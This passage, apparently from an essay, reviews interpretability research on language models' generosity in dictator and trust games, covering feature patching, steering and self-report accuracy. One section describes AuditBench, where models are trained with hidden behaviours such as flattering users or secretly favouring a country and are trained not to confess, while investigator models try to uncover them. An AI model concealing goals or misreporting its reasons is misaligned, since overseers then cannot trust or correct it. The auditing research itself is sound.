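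Zhang and colleagues subtracted the model's state under the selfish prompt from its state under the generous one, and scored each feature by how far the difference pointed in its direction. They repeated this with eight variations on the prompts, which changed the amount of money or replaced "generous" and "selfish" with words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept the features whose scores had the same sign every time and selected the 2,048 with the largest average scores, about 0.024% of all features.

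Zhang and colleagues then sorted these features by the other tasks in which they were active. They called features "System 2", or deliberative, if they were relatively more active on arithmetic and reasoning problems, and "System 1", or heuristic, if they were relatively more active on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They acknowledge that these labels don't establish that the model thinks in either way. "Deliberative" may partly mean "numerical", since one deliberative feature makes the model more likely to write "split" or "50", and another makes it more likely to write "zero" or "0".

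### Patching and steering

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the features affect giving. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 under the generous prompt and 1 under the selfish one. They would run the generous prompt but set the activation to 1, leaving the rest of the model alone. If the feature affects giving, the model should give less.

| Features patched | Number | Fall in giving from 49.1%, in percentage points |
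|---|---|---|
| All selected features | 2,048 | 18.6 |
| Deliberative and heuristic | 655 | 18.8 |
| Deliberative only | 328 | 10.3 |
| Heuristic only | 327 | 1.0 |
| Random sample of the unclassified features | 327 | about 0.5 |

Patching all the selected features closed about two-thirds of the 27-point gap, so the rest of the persona's effect must come from other parts of the model's state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the deliberative features influence the final gift more directly than the heuristic ones do. However, the heuristic features matter more than they appear to when patched alone. Patching them alone lowered giving by 1.0 point and patching the deliberative features alone lowered it by 10.3, but patching both groups together lowered it by 18.8. The heuristic features therefore added 8.5 points to the effect of patching the deliberative ones. An analyst who patched only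 one group at a time would miss this, just as an analyst who removed one motive at a time would miss both if either were enough to produce the choice.

Steering uses the same features when the prompt has no persona. In the example above, the feature's activation differs by 3 between the two prompts, so steering adds 3 times the feature's direction to the model's state to make the model more generous, or subtracts the same amount to make it more selfish. Steering with all 655 classified features moved the model's gifts towards half when the aim was generosity and towards zero when the aim was selfishness.

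The same steering worked in games that Zhang and colleagues hadn't used to find the features. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering. Generous steering also raised offers in the ultimatum game and contributions in the public goods game.

As a placebo test, they steered the model while it answered three short arithmetic puzzles, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. The answers hardly changed, so steering doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers. But each puzzle has one right answer, and steering that is too weak to change an answer the model is confident in could still change its choice between $40 and $50, where neither is wrong.

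Other results in the paper suggest that the features aren't only about other people. Zhang and colleagues also steered the model while it divided $100 between a safe and a risky asset, or between today and next year. They say the results are consistent with evidence that people's social, risk and time preferences are correlated, which implies that steering affected these choices too. A simpler explanation is that the features encode something like "hold on to less of the $100". In both the risky-asset and dictator prompts, the model has to give a number x, and 100 − x is described as the amount it keeps.

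### "Give more" or "make payoffs equal"?

Zhang and colleagues found the features by contrasting a model told to be generous with one told to be selfish. Neither instruction mentions equality, so the features may encode "give more". In the plain game, giving more brings the payoffs closer together as long as the gift is below half, so the features could make payoffs more equal without encoding equality.

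The dictator games with multipliers can help distinguish between these possibilities. In one version, the other player received 25 cents for each dollar the model gave up, and in another, $4. If the model gives up x dollars and the multiplier is m, payoffs are equal when 100 − x = mx, so the model equalizes them by giving up $80 at a multiplier of 0.25 and $20 at a multiplier of 4. The table shows where generous steering should move the model under four interpretations of the features.

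| What the features might encode | Multiplier 0.25 | Plain game | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give more | up | up | up |
| Make payoffs equal | towards $80 | towards $50 | towards $20 |
| Raise the total | towards $0 | no effect | towards $100 |
| Give half | towards $50 | towards $50 | towards $50 |

Zhang and colleagues report that generous steering raised transfers at both multipliers, but they don't give the averages. The increase at 0.25 counts against the idea that the model was trying to raise the total payoff, because each dollar it gave up reduced the total by 75 cents. The increase at 4 counts against the idea that it was trying to equalize payoffs, unless it was giving less than the equalizing amount of $20 before the steering. They found similar results at a multiplier of 10, where the equalizing amount is about $9. The model gave $46 in the plain game, so equality could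 explain these increases only if the model gave far less at multipliers of 4 and 10 before the steering.

Both "give more" and "give half" remain possible. The results of the plain game favour "give half", because steering towards generosity concentrated the gifts at $50 instead of pushing them higher. The average gifts at the two multipliers would help distinguish them, since a model that encodes "give half" should stop near $50 at both multipliers.

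The model's objective could also be equal payoffs, with bad arithmetic leading it to the wrong allocation. It had to answer immediately, and half is an obvious guess without solving the equation. An experimenter could test this by listing the payoffs. With a multiplier of 4, giving up $20 produces (80, 80) and giving up $50 produces (50, 200). If generous steering moves the model towards (50, 200) when both allocations are listed, poor arithmetic can't be the reason.

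Another test uses the responder's role in the ultimatum game, where Zhang and colleagues asked the model for the smallest offer it would accept. That amount should fall if steering makes the model give more weight to the other player's money, and move closer to half if it makes the model give more weight to equality. Zhang and colleagues describe the effects of generous steering only as more prosocial, which could mean either change.

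In a different model, the steering direction does seem to encode something closer to "give more". *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B along the average difference between its altruistic and non-altruistic answers to moral dilemmas. The average gift in a $100 dictator game rose from $15 to as much as $55. Some gifts must therefore have exceeded half, leaving the payoffs less equal than an even split. Steering away from altruism was less reliable. Strong steering in that direction increased the model's offers, so altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside the model.

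Sun and Zhang also built a separate direction for how altruistic the model expects others to be. Steering along it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering along the altruism direction did. In the trust game, an investor may send more because she expects more back, so Zhang and colleagues could check whether their steering also changes the return that the model predicts. If it does, the jump in investment to 43.2% may come partly from a change in the model's beliefs about that return.

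A better way to look for a concern for equality would be to contrast a prompt that tells the model to make payoffs equal with one that tells it to give as much as it can. At a multiplier of 4, the model should give $20 under the first prompt and $100 under the second. Features that distinguish the two prompts could then be switched off while the model plays without a persona. Steering shows that adding the features is enough to change a gift, but only removing them would show whether the model's usual gift of 46.4% depends on them.

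### What people and models say about their reasons

An experimenter could also ask the agent to explain its choice. People sometimes explain their decisions accurately, but they can also deceive themselves, as the dictators in James Konow's experiment apparently did when they judged that a better-paid stranger deserved more. A language model's explanation may be even less reliable, because its training rewarded it for producing text that people approve of.

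Sun and Zhang asked their model to briefly justify every decision, and had another model rate how altruistic or forgiving each response was. In one game, the steered model chose how much to compensate another player for a $100 loss it had caused. Increasing the altruism steering tripled the ratings but raised the payments by only half. In trust games where the other player had previously betrayed the model, steering towards forgiveness made the responses sound more forgiving but made the model send less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed sending a cautious amount, around $30. Strong steering also made the text less coherent, so these results may exaggerate how much words and choices differ in ordinary use.

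To measure how accurate a model's explanations are, researchers need to know its preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained preferences into GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They invented 100 characters, each with random weights on five attributes of some product. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos according to features such as size and ceiling height. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute when choosing for that character.

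The weights the models reported correlated with the weights that best explained their choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before the training on choices, there was almost no correlation, so common sense can't explain the result. But 0.54 is modest. If the weights followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a report that accurate would get the sign of a weight right only about 68% of the time. Examples of correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75, which corresponds to getting the sign right about 77% of the time.

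Plunkett and colleagues compared the models' reports with what the models did, not with what training was supposed to teach them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same standard and calls it faithfulness. In an allocation game, an experimenter could ask a model how much weight it gives to its own payoff, the other player's payoff and the gap between them, then compare the answers with weights fitted to its choices. A model that says it values equality might still be following the rule "give half". The answers could help the experimenter choose which menus to try next, but they shouldn't replace testing the model on those menus.

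### Testing the methods on known objectives

A method for finding an objective is more credible if it works on models whose objectives the researchers already know. Buchanan and Foster ran such a test for attitudes to risk, and recovered almost exactly the penalties they had trained into two models. The test was fairly easy because they trained the models to reproduce the odds implied by a particular formula and then fitted that same formula, whereas an analyst studying an ordinary model doesn't know which formula to fit.

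In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Some versions learned from example conversations. Others learned from documents describing the behaviour, an approach inspired by a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues. The researchers also trained every version not to confess. A language model acting as an investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

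The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool, which used another model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit, and steering the suspect model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Tools for examining the models' internals helped with some of the models trained on documents, but hardly at all with those trained on conversations.

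These results give reason for caution about reading objectives from a model's features, though they don't directly test Zhang and colleagues' method. The investigator saw which features were active on 50 general questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared two nearly identical prompts and then intervened on the features that differed. Their question was also narrower, since they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. A hidden behaviour also isn't necessarily an objective, since a model can flatter users out of habit and keep doing so when flattery stops working.

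A direct test would train several copies of one model to pursue different objectives that all produce a $50 gift in the plain $100 game. One copy would make payoffs equal, another would give half, and a third would maximize the total but give half when every option had the same total. Analysts would see each copy's choices in the plain game and could freely patch or steer its features. They would then predict how much it gives when each dollar given is multiplied by 4, where the three copies should give $20, $50 and $100. Analysts who learned nothing from the features would be right about a third of the time. The experimenter should train each objective in more than one way, so that analysts can't succeed by recognizing the training method instead of the objective.
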